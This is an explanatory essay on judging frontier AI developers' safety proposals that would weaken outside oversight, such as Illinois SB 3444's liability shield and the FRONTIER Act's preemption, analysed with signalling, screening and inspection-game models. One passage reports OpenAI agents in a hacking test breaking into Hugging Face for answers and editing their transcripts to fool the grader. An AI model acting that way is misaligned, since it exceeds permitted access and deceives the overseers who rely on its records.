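# Judging AI developers' safety proposals that would reduce outside oversight

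## What is being judged, and why outsiders find it hard

Companies that train the most capable AI models often propose safety rules for themselves, such as publishing safety plans, hiring auditors, reporting accidents or letting government scientists test a model before release. American laws call these companies frontier developers and define them by computing power, revenue or spending. Some of their proposals also include a term that would weaken external oversight, meaning the power of legislatures, agencies, courts and independent evaluators to see what a company does and to make it stop or pay. Legislators and the public have to judge the whole proposal, usually without seeing what the developer's systems can do.

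An Illinois bill is an example of this trade. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website, and had followed the protocol before release. An event counts as a critical harm if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does $1 billion or more of damage to property. The cause also has to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be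 a crime if a person did it. The bill has not become law. The Senate returned it to a committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* status page.

The bill's safeguard is publication. The protocol has to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity, but a "high-level summary" is enough, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The bill does not set a level of safety that the protocol must reach. A developer that expects no material difference from a model it has already evaluated may skip both documents.

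Illinois would give up the claim for negligence, which lets injured people sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness or intent, which is much harder. A developer could write a poor plan in good faith, follow it, release a model that helped someone kill a hundred people, and owe the families nothing. A state can require safety plans without granting this shield, as California did in 2025 when it required developers to publish safety frameworks.

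### The forms of oversight that a proposal can take away

State law is the form of outside oversight that these proposals most often would reduce, because several states have passed frontier AI statutes and Congress has not. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. A federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a floor overrides only weaker state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released an outline that turns this clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

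The practical difference is who may respond to an unforeseen danger. Under a ceiling, a state that learns of one has to wait for Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ceiling on that ground, telling a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, argued that states will define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That burden is real, though its size is unknown. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure rests on its own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI.

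Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It covers dangers that legislators did not anticipate, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. A liability shield, or safe harbour, protects a company from such suits if it meets stated conditions. A shield differs from a law that merely creates no new right to sue. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* criticized SB 315, the frontier AI law Illinois enacted in July 2026, because individuals cannot sue under it. That is a gap, but SB 3444 would have gone further by removing claims that people already have.

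A court order can stop conduct before anyone is hurt. But judges need a law to apply, so when a state statute is preempted, the state's attorney general can no longer get orders under it. Companies also use courts to challenge state laws. The developer xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

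An agency with the power to halt a model can act before anyone is harmed or sues. Legislators have been wary of granting anything close to this power. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained shutdown obligations for models past certain risk thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, found that none of the newer ones in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived those obligations. The federal government has some powers outside AI law, and in June 2026 it used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A proposal can also leave a halting power in place but require more proof before an agency can use it. If that proof is on the developer's servers, the effect is nearly the same as removing the power.

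Public disclosure lets journalists, outside researchers and voters check both the developer and the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports sent to the responsible federal official from Freedom of Information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, although the regulator would still receive unredacted copies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's weapons knowledge could itself do damage. But under the exemption, nobody outside government could tell whether the official had read the report properly.

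The last form is the right to choose the auditor. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its practices, and it is usually called an auditor when it checks compliance. If the developer picks and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the next contract. State lawmakers have not settled whether to require an independent evaluator at all. California asks developers only to disclose whether they used one, while Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS.

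### What outsiders cannot see

Opaque capabilities are abilities that outsiders cannot observe, and the term covers both the model and the company. The two problems need different remedies.

The more familiar problem is that outsiders have limited knowledge of the model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, conceded this in a September 2026 post attacking Anthropic and OpenAI: "I don't see what you see in the lab" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). The developers do not see everything either. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers, and then tried to fool the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. An outsider who asks for a test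 record may therefore get one that the model has edited. Direct access to models helps, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has agreements to examine models from five developers before release.

Testing a model cannot show whether its developer is able to do what it promises, such as spotting a misbehaving system in time, keeping thieves away from the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and holding back a profitable release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if he means it, whether the company would stop depends on what its staff would notice, who would decide and how much money would be at stake. Evidence about this can be found in incident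 logs, interviews with staff and the company's past conduct.

A company can also fall short without lying. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who generally supports stronger rules, credits Anthropic and OpenAI for promising evaluators "employee-like access" but says the access has fallen short because the companies have intellectual property to guard. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own internal safety policy, which he takes as proof that a developer can file one document for the law and keep another "for real". That reading is uncharitable, since a legal filing and an internal policy do different jobs. Still, the example shows how little a published plan reveals about how a company behaves.

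Both problems apply to SB 3444. Outsiders cannot tell whether the published thresholds are sensible because they cannot see the model. They also cannot see into the company, so they cannot tell whether it followed its protocol, as the shield requires. Victims would have to prove a breach from the developer's own records.

### Why motive settles little

A proposal can serve both the company and the public, so the company's gain doesn't prove the offer is a trick, though suspicion usually starts there. Sacks, for example, told Anthropic and OpenAI that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive product liability and because customers want predictable models. If he is right, self-interest would lead the companies to the caution that safety advocates ask for. But liability is one of the reasons for that caution, and a liability shield would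 remove it.

A developer's good intentions don't make a bad clause acceptable either, because executives leave and companies change hands while the statute stays on the books. A proposal is better judged by the duties it would create and the powers it would remove. Five questions help with this: what oversight would exist without the deal, whether the developer would give anything up, who concedes first, who checks compliance, and what happens after a failure.

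The only proper use of a developer's motives is as evidence of how it will behave, and they matter most where a proposal leaves it a choice. SB 3444, for example, would let developers make "appropriate redactions" and describe "potential actions" that they "may take" at each threshold. Readers have to guess how a company would use that discretion, and its interests are a fair guide. When a duty is fixed and someone else enforces it, the company's reasons for accepting it hardly matter.

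### The charge against stricter rules

Self-interest can also lead a developer to support tougher regulation. Audits and reports cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large firm can absorb the expense when a small rival may not be able to. Liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does, so it falls most heavily on firms with the most powerful and widely used products. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument as part of a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules, or the officials, that are supposed to restrain it.

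Sacks has made this charge for more than a year. In October 2025, after Anthropic backed California's transparency law, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, made a similar charge in September 2026, just after Amodei asked for new rules and a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said that companies asking for both want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

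Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered the 2025 charge by pointing to thresholds that exempt startups. Illinois's SB 315, for example, applies to models from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Daily Herald reported. Such thresholds protect small firms well, but they do less for a challenger that has just passed the threshold. The American Conservative puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture, a consulting firm it hired as an evaluator, at $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or two-fifths of the revenue of a company just over the Illinois threshold. A smaller developer would presumably buy a smaller service, so this is an upper bound, but the worry about challengers has some substance if Congress makes such arrangements compulsory.

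Other parts of the charge now look weaker. Townhall criticized Amodei because his September essay left out product liability. In November he wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Sacks objected that the two companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, by Amodei's account. Amodei argues for a law because it also binds firms that would never volunteer. On the antitrust waiver, the critics have the stronger argument for now. Any request for more legal relief than the safeguard needs deserves suspicion, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies could discuss safety without a waiver.

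### The setting in December 2026

Federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. In September several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, teams to verify them, third-party auditors and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Developers are still subject to existing law. Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how current liability law might apply to them.

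The binding rules on frontier AI come from California, Illinois and New York. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. New York also requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. CSIS observed that the most burdensome state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law, so even the binding rules require much that the leading developers already do.

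Members of Congress have proposed different approaches. Obernolte and Trahan first circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Trahan may now advance her reworked bill without Obernolte. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Amodei's outline of November 30 would let the government block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

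Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither margin reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A frontier AI law in 2027 would therefore probably need some Republican votes or the president's signature. Preemption is the obvious concession to offer, and in late November people in Washington were already asking what the industry would give in return, such as audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protection.

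## Tests from negotiation theory

Legislators considering trading preemption for audits face a problem that economists have studied since the 1970s. One side knows something the other needs to know, and gains if the other guesses wrong. Employers face this problem when they hire strangers, as do governments when they set prices for a monopoly whose costs they can't see. Economists study what an offer in such cases reveals about whoever makes it. The numbers in the examples below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

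### How much an assurance is worth

A developer loses nothing by saying that its models are safe, and economists call a message like this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information, and that it carries more when the two sides want similar things. In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response determines how well both of them do. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

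Suppose a model's danger can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the developer wants rules that are 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate every figure by 0.1, so the regulator would stop believing them. The developer can still credibly send one of two vague messages. "Low" means a danger of up to 0.7 and "high" means anything above that, and the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.35 or 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers on either side of that point prefer the honest message. If the developer wants rules 0.25 looser, even vague messages stop being credible and the regulator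 learns nothing.

A report of "low" danger therefore covers some fairly dangerous models, while an admission of high danger is more precise because it goes against the speaker's interest. But the listener has to know what the speaker's interest is. If Sacks is right that Anthropic profits from alarm, its warnings deserve the same skepticism that critics apply to other companies' reassurances.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats research on verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, as a separate branch from cheap talk. In this setting, a company's silence suggests bad test results, because a company with good ones would want to show them. The inference is weaker for AI developers, who have legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. It also assumes that the records are genuine, and OpenAI's agents altered their records in July 2026.

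### Acts that a careless company would avoid

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell strong applicants from weak ones before hiring them. In his example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. After paying for 1.5 units, a strong worker is left with 1.25 and a weak worker with 0.5. Either would get 1 without schooling, so only strong workers study, and employers are correct to believe that educated workers are strong. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

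Schooling separates the workers because it is less of a burden for the better ones. Spence notes that if the burden were equal, both kinds would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that asks for legal relief. Suppose the relief is worth 100 to any developer, and in return the developer must admit auditors who can halt a release. These auditors would rarely stop a careful developer, so it would lose 20 to paperwork and occasional delay. They would often stop a careless developer, which would lose 150. If developers may choose their own auditors, the careless one can find lenient auditors and lose 30 instead.

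| Safeguard offered for relief worth 100 | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who can halt releases | Gains 80 and accepts | Loses 50 and refuses |
| Auditors chosen by the company | Gains 80 and accepts | Gains 70 and accepts |

Acceptance identifies the careful developer in the first row but doesn't distinguish the two developers in the second, although the two offers could look nearly identical in a press release. Legislators can also spoil a good test by offering too much relief. With auditors who can halt releases, any relief worth between 20 and 150 attracts only the careful developer, while relief worth 200 would attract both.

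Real companies are less predictable, so acceptance usually shifts the odds without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose outsiders start out thinking that a developer is as likely to be careful as careless, a probability of 0.5. They expect 90% of careful developers to accept a given term and 20% of careless ones. The probability that a developer who accepts is careful is then

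(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If 90% of careless developers would accept too, the estimate stays at 0.5. Starting beliefs also matter. An outsider who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.53 on the same evidence, which is one reason people who see a company sign the same pledge can reasonably disagree about it.

Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone gets the schooling and it conveys nothing, because employers assume the worst of anyone without it. Published safety frameworks may be becoming uninformative in the same way, now that state law requires them of every large developer. A safeguard that pays for itself is uninformative for a similar reason. Protecting model weights from thieves is profitable for any developer, so it is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Both measures may still be worth having, because a safeguard can reduce danger without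 revealing anything about the company. Legislators should know whether a measure reduces danger or shows how careful the developer is.

### Different ways of paying

Political scientists used the idea to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished sinking costs, such as paying to mobilize troops, from tying hands, or arranging to suffer later if one backs down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev found that leaders can bluff when one act does both. Mobilization is such an act because it costs money and also improves the odds of winning a war.

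Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Spend money on outside testing |
| Instalment | Later | No | Sign a long contract with an evaluator that it cannot cancel |
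| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Accept a fine that falls due if it breaks its promise |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes | Pay a deposit that it recovers by keeping its promise |

Developers tend to advertise sunk costs, which are often the least useful for telling careful companies from careless ones. A large sum spent on evaluators costs both the same, so it separates them only if the careless company expects to gain less from being trusted. There is no obvious reason why it would. By contrast, a fine or a forfeited deposit falls mainly on companies that break their word.

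These costs do persuade people. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved they thought a leader was. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The result for low costs is a reason for caution, because the experiments measured what observers believed and could not measure whether the sender deserved to be believed. A developer could win considerable trust with a deposit too small to affect its behaviour.

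### Letting the developer choose from a menu

In the examples so far, the company makes the offer. A government can also write several offers and see which one the company picks, which economists call screening. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how a regulator should regulate a monopoly when only the firm knows its costs. The regulator commits in advance to a price and a subsidy for each cost the firm might report, chosen so that the firm does best by telling the truth.

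A legislature could similarly offer developers two options for legal relief. The strict option might offer relief worth 100 in return for auditors who can halt releases, at the same costs as before. The mild option might offer relief worth 30 in return for public reports and a yearly inspection, which cost a careful developer 5 and a careless one 25. The careful developer would choose the strict option, since it gains 80 from that and only 25 from the mild one. The careless developer would choose the mild option, since it gains 5 from that and would lose 50 from the strict one. The legislature could then tell the two apart by their choices.

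If the strict option were the only one available, any relief above 20 would attract a careful developer. Once the mild option offers that developer a gain of 25, the strict option has to offer relief above 45. A generous voluntary tier for companies that want less scrutiny therefore increases the relief needed to get anyone to accept more scrutiny.

A regulator that uses a menu also needs something to offer firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem when the regulator cannot pay the firm, and found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. Congress can offer legal relief, but it may not want to offer much. In that case, a single rule for every large developer could be better than a menu.

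### What the public gets by refusing

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to judge an offer against their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, the best result they could get without the other side's consent. For a safety proposal, this baseline is the oversight that would exist if legislators rejected the proposal. People often use today's law as the baseline instead, which can make a poor offer look good.

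Suppose outsiders have a 0.3 chance of detecting a serious safety failure at a developer today, and the developer's proposal would raise this to 0.5. Suppose also that if legislators refuse the proposal, there is an even chance that they will pass a law that raises detection to 0.7, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.3. Refusing then gives an expected chance of 0.5 (half of 0.7 plus half of 0.3), the same as accepting. If the proposal also requires the public to give up anything, such as the right to sue, accepting it leaves the public worse off than refusing would.

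In this example, the offer is better than refusal only if the law has less than a one-half chance of passing. If the offer takes effect at once and the law would need a year, refusal gives an average of 0.46 over five years, so the offer is slightly better, though an offer with a federal ceiling would prevent the states from improving on 0.5 during those years. The calculations are simple, but the chance of the law is hard to estimate, and the people who estimate it often have a stake in the result. Lobbyists who want a deal will say that Congress is deadlocked, and campaigners who oppose it will say that a strong law is close.

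The estimate also goes out of date. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft with a three-year ceiling may have looked like the most that Congress would pass. Since the November elections the chance of a stricter law has probably risen, although Trump could still veto one. A developer that expects its position to weaken has reason to settle early, while the public has reason to wait unless the danger is growing faster than the chance of a stricter law.

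### Voluntary measures that head off a law

A proposal can change the baseline it is compared with, because a public that sees companies behaving better may stop pressing for legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers must spend time and money to get a law passed, and firms can discourage them from trying by restraining themselves just enough that the remaining benefit of a law isn't worth the effort. They tested part of the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew.

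Voluntary measures that head off a law can still benefit the public. Say a law would be worth 30 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 10, for a net gain of 20. Firms can prevent the campaign by volunteering measures worth slightly more than 20, because a law would then add less than the 10 it would cost to win. The public does at least as well as it would have by campaigning, and the firms avoid the rest of the law's burden. Maxwell and his co-authors set out conditions under which everyone is better off this way.

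The bargain depends on the public's ability to campaign again, and preemption weakens that ability. Suppose a federal ceiling stops states from passing stricter laws, so campaigners have to win in Congress and the cost of a campaign rises from 10 to 25. The firms can now cut their voluntary measures to just over 5 and still face no campaign. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise, because a safety programme can shrink through ordinary budget decisions once the pressure that produced it has gone. Voluntary measures therefore deserve less trust when they come in a package that removes the threat of a law.

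Voluntary programmes can lead to less enforcement as well as less legislation. Innes and Sam (2008) list reasons why firms cut pollution voluntarily, including the wish for fewer inspections and the hope of avoiding future liability or boycotts. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, found the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", but he also gave the innocent explanation that some firms save money by wasting less.

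Lyon (2000) also suggested, in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, that governments may settle for weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. In that case, refusing the agreement would gain nothing. An observer can't tell from the text whether this happened or whether the agreement successfully forestalled a law. That requires a separate judgement about whether the law had a real chance of passing.

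### Why it matters who goes first

In economics, a hold-up can happen after one side of a deal makes a commitment it can't easily undo. The other side can then demand better terms because the first can no longer walk away.

A safety package has this problem if the public's concession takes effect first. Suppose a bill preempts state law as soon as the president signs it, but the auditors can't start until an agency writes rules for them two years later. The developer then has relief worth 100 before any audits begin, and it can lobby for weak rules, challenge them in court or take its time. A careful developer that gets rid of the auditors saves 20 and risks only that Congress will repeal the relief. If the chance of repeal is 10%, the expected loss is 10, so even the careful developer gains by resisting. It would cooperate only if the chance of repeal were above 20%.

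This also means that signing no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, because both now sign. The careless developer would have refused auditors because they would cost it 150. Now it can accept the deal, take the relief and fight the rules, and it expects to keep about 90 of the 100.

Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* describes a similar problem between states. Two states may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both because one is growing stronger and cannot commit to honouring the terms later. A developer whose wealth and technical lead are increasing is hard to bargain with for the same reason, whatever its current managers intend.

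Some concessions are also difficult to reverse. If Congress repealed a ceiling after three years, the states would still have to rebuild the enforcement offices they had closed and rehire staff who had left. A family harmed while a liability shield was in force would probably not regain its claim after the shield was repealed. Legislators should therefore consider how long recovery would take as well as whether the statute permits it.

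Developers have the reverse worry. A company that opens its systems to government evaluators can't take back what they learn, and a later Congress might tighten the rules without granting the promised relief, so developers can fairly object to going first. Both sides can reduce their risk by moving in steps. For instance, a statute could delay preemption until an agency certifies that the auditors are at work, and then extend it one subject at a time.

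### Contingent terms

Many disputes about safety proposals are about the future. The developer says that a serious failure is very unlikely, its critics say that it is fairly likely, and neither can prove its forecast before the vote. Negotiators can deal with this by adding a contingent term, a clause that automatically changes the deal if a stated event happens. Each side is then in effect betting on its own forecast.

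Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious failure at 1%. Legislators propose that its relief from oversight, worth 100, should end if one occurs. By the developer's own forecast, this clause lowers the expected value of the relief by about 1. Critics who put the chance at 20% think the clause is worth about 20. Both sides should therefore be glad to accept it. If the developer refuses, either it doesn't believe its forecast or it distrusts whoever would declare that a failure had happened.

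*Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that commissioned designs from an artist and offered her a royalty on each set it sold. The company needed her to believe that it would sell many sets, but the offer suggested that it feared selling few and wanted her to share the loss. It eventually paid her a fixed fee and carried the risk itself. A developer that wants oversight reduced permanently, whatever happens, is asking the public to carry the risk that its forecast is wrong, much as the company first asked the artist to share its risk.

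The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School says such terms also expose deceptive claims and enforce themselves, since nobody has to reopen the talks when something goes wrong. Self-enforcement is especially useful against hold-up. In the earlier example, the developer resisted the auditors because repeal was unlikely. If its relief lapses automatically when the auditors are not in place by a fixed date, the careful developer would lose 100 to save 20, so it cooperates. The program also warns that the penalty has to be large enough to keep the other party on target.

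Whether a contingent term works depends on its details. If a liability shield lapses only for later accidents, the victims of the first one get nothing. If the clause relies on the developer to report the event that ends its relief, the developer has a reason to hide failures, which may be worse than having no clause. The triggering event should be one that outsiders would learn of anyway, or that a court or agency can establish over the developer's objection.

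Legislators can't list every way an AI system might fail, either. In *Complexity and Contract*, MacLeod (2000) studied contracts between parties who may have to respond to an unforeseen event before they can renegotiate. He concluded that written contingencies suit simple relationships, while complex ones do better with subjective judgement of performance. In a statute, this would mean giving an official or panel the discretion to declare a failure that the drafters did not foresee. Developers will probably resist such discretion, and they can fairly ask who would hold it.

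Politics may also make contingent agreements harder to reach. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are less likely to build such agreements when their concern for the relationship and their concern about being held to account are out of balance. Politicians bargaining in front of their own supporters seem prone to this imbalance.

### Taking a package apart

Developers usually present a package as a single choice, but legislators can learn more by asking about its parts separately. For example, if a developer offers to accept audits in exchange for preemption and a liability shield, legislators can ask whether it would accept audits with preemption alone, and then with the shield alone.

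If preemption is worth 60 to the developer, the shield is worth 40, and audits reduce the deal's value to it by 20, it should accept audits in exchange for either one. If it refuses audits in exchange for preemption alone, then audits must reduce the deal's value by more than preemption adds, and the developer's account of the deal was wrong. If it still accepts audits in exchange for the shield alone, it values the shield more than preemption. Refusals are useful because each one puts a limit on a number the company would rather keep private.

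An answer given in a meeting is still weak evidence, because the developer knows why it is being asked and isn't bound by what it says. Its lobbying is better evidence. A company that says it supports audits in principle can show this by backing a bill that contains only audits, and outsiders can see whether it does. A developer can have honest reasons for insisting on a package, though. It might reasonably say that it can afford a federal audit or several state audits but not both, which would be a real reason to link audits to preemption. That argument doesn't justify including the liability shield, which has little to do with the number of audits.

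### Where these tests can mislead

The signalling examples all rely on costs that outsiders have to guess. The first works because the careless developer would lose 150. If the true figure were 80, it would gain 20 by accepting, and the legislators would take it for a careful company. The cost of a halted release depends on the developer's plans, rivals and finances, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate how much a safeguard would hurt. A safeguard that hurts every developer is not necessarily a better signal. Spence pointed out that raising the required schooling beyond the level that separates the workers wastes resources without improving the sorting.

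A company's choice also depends on what it believes about itself. A developer that wrongly thinks it is careful will expect the auditors to cost it 20, and it will accept. Costly signals can expose a company that knows it is cutting corners, but they do little to expose an overconfident one. This gap is serious because developers do not fully understand their own models, and only direct checking can close it.

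Refusal is also ambiguous. A sincere developer may reject auditors with the power to halt a release because it fears that the government would use that power for political ends, and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models make this easy to imagine. Suppose that for this reason only 50% of careful developers would accept the term, instead of 90%, while 20% of careless ones still would. If the initial probability that a developer is careful is 0.5, acceptance raises it to 0.71, which is still informative. Refusal lowers it to 0.38, compared with 0.11 under the earlier figures. Outsiders should therefore read less into a refusal than into an acceptance. They can also test the developer's explanation by proposing that another body, such as a federal court, hold the same power. A company that objects only to an agency holding the power should be willing to accept the court.

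### The five questions

A legislator or journalist can use the five questions raised earlier to apply these ideas without the arithmetic. The list is this reference's own synthesis of work by the economists and political scientists above. Which questions matter most depends on the case. A weak offer may be worth taking if the baseline is bad enough, and a strong offer can be dangerous if the public cannot reverse its concession and the developer faces no consequences for failing.

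1. What would exist without the deal? The comparison should cover the same years as the deal and include state laws, lawsuits that people could still bring and any bill with a real chance of passing.
2. Would a careless developer offer the same? It would if the large developers already do what the offer requires, or if the company controls how strictly anyone applies it.
3. What does each side give up first, and can it be recovered? The effective dates in the bill answer the first half. The second half depends on how many votes a repeal would need and on what would be left to restore.
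4. Can outsiders check without the developer's goodwill? An evaluator depends on goodwill if the developer can narrow its access, edit its findings or decline to renew its contract.
5. What happens automatically on failure? The text should name the event, the person who declares it and the protection that the developer then loses. If it says only that the parties will review the arrangement, the answer is nothing.

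## Checking a developer whose capabilities cannot be seen

Costly signals do little to expose a developer that is wrong about its own models, so outsiders also have to inspect. They can never inspect everything, because their time is limited and they see only part of what a company does. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the US arms control agency commissioned game theorists in the early 1960s to study how inspectors should verify arms treaties. Their reasoning applies to anyone who has promised to follow a rule and could gain by breaking it.

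### How much inspection deters a breach

Suppose the law requires a developer to run certain safety tests before every release. Skipping them gains the developer g if nobody notices and costs it p if an inspector finds out. An inspector examines a given release with probability q, and an inspector who does so detects the skipped tests with probability d. The chance of getting caught is therefore qd, and the developer's expected gain from skipping the tests is

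(1 − qd) × g − qd × p.

Complying gains it nothing, so compliance pays when this figure is zero or less, which happens when

qd ≥ g ÷ (g + p).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same threshold for law enforcement, and Avenhaus derives it for arms control. With g = 1 and p = 4, the developer complies if its chance of getting caught is at least 0.2. If each inspection has a 25% chance of detecting a breach, inspectors have to examine 80% of releases. If the chance is only 10%, even examining every release will not deter the developer.

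The penalty matters as much as the inspectors, as the table shows for a gain of 1.

| Penalty | Chance of getting caught that deters | Releases to inspect if d = 0.25 | Releases to inspect if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 40% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Cannot deter | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

A liability shield also weakens inspection, because damages that a court might award are part of the penalty. Suppose a deal brings in auditors who raise the chance of getting caught from 0.25 to 0.4, but also includes a shield that cuts the penalty from 4 to 1. Before the deal, the developer complied because a 0.2 chance of getting caught was enough to deter it. After the deal, deterring it takes a 0.5 chance, so it stops complying.

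How far this applies to a real bill depends on its wording. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the penalty for breaking a published protocol would remain, at least formally, but the penalty for writing a weak one would mostly disappear. The calculation also assumes that companies are purely self-interested, but many follow rules because their staff would object if they didn't.

Inspectors have incentives too. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors report the political scientist George Tsebelis's finding that a larger penalty changes how often inspectors inspect but not the rate of violations. Suppose an inspection costs an agency 0.1, catching a breach is worth 1 to it, and each inspection catches a quarter of breaches. Inspecting is worthwhile for the agency only if at least 40% of developers are in breach. When fewer are, the agency cuts back, and breaches rise again. If Congress raised the penalty, the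 agency could inspect less often, and the breach rate would still settle at 40%.

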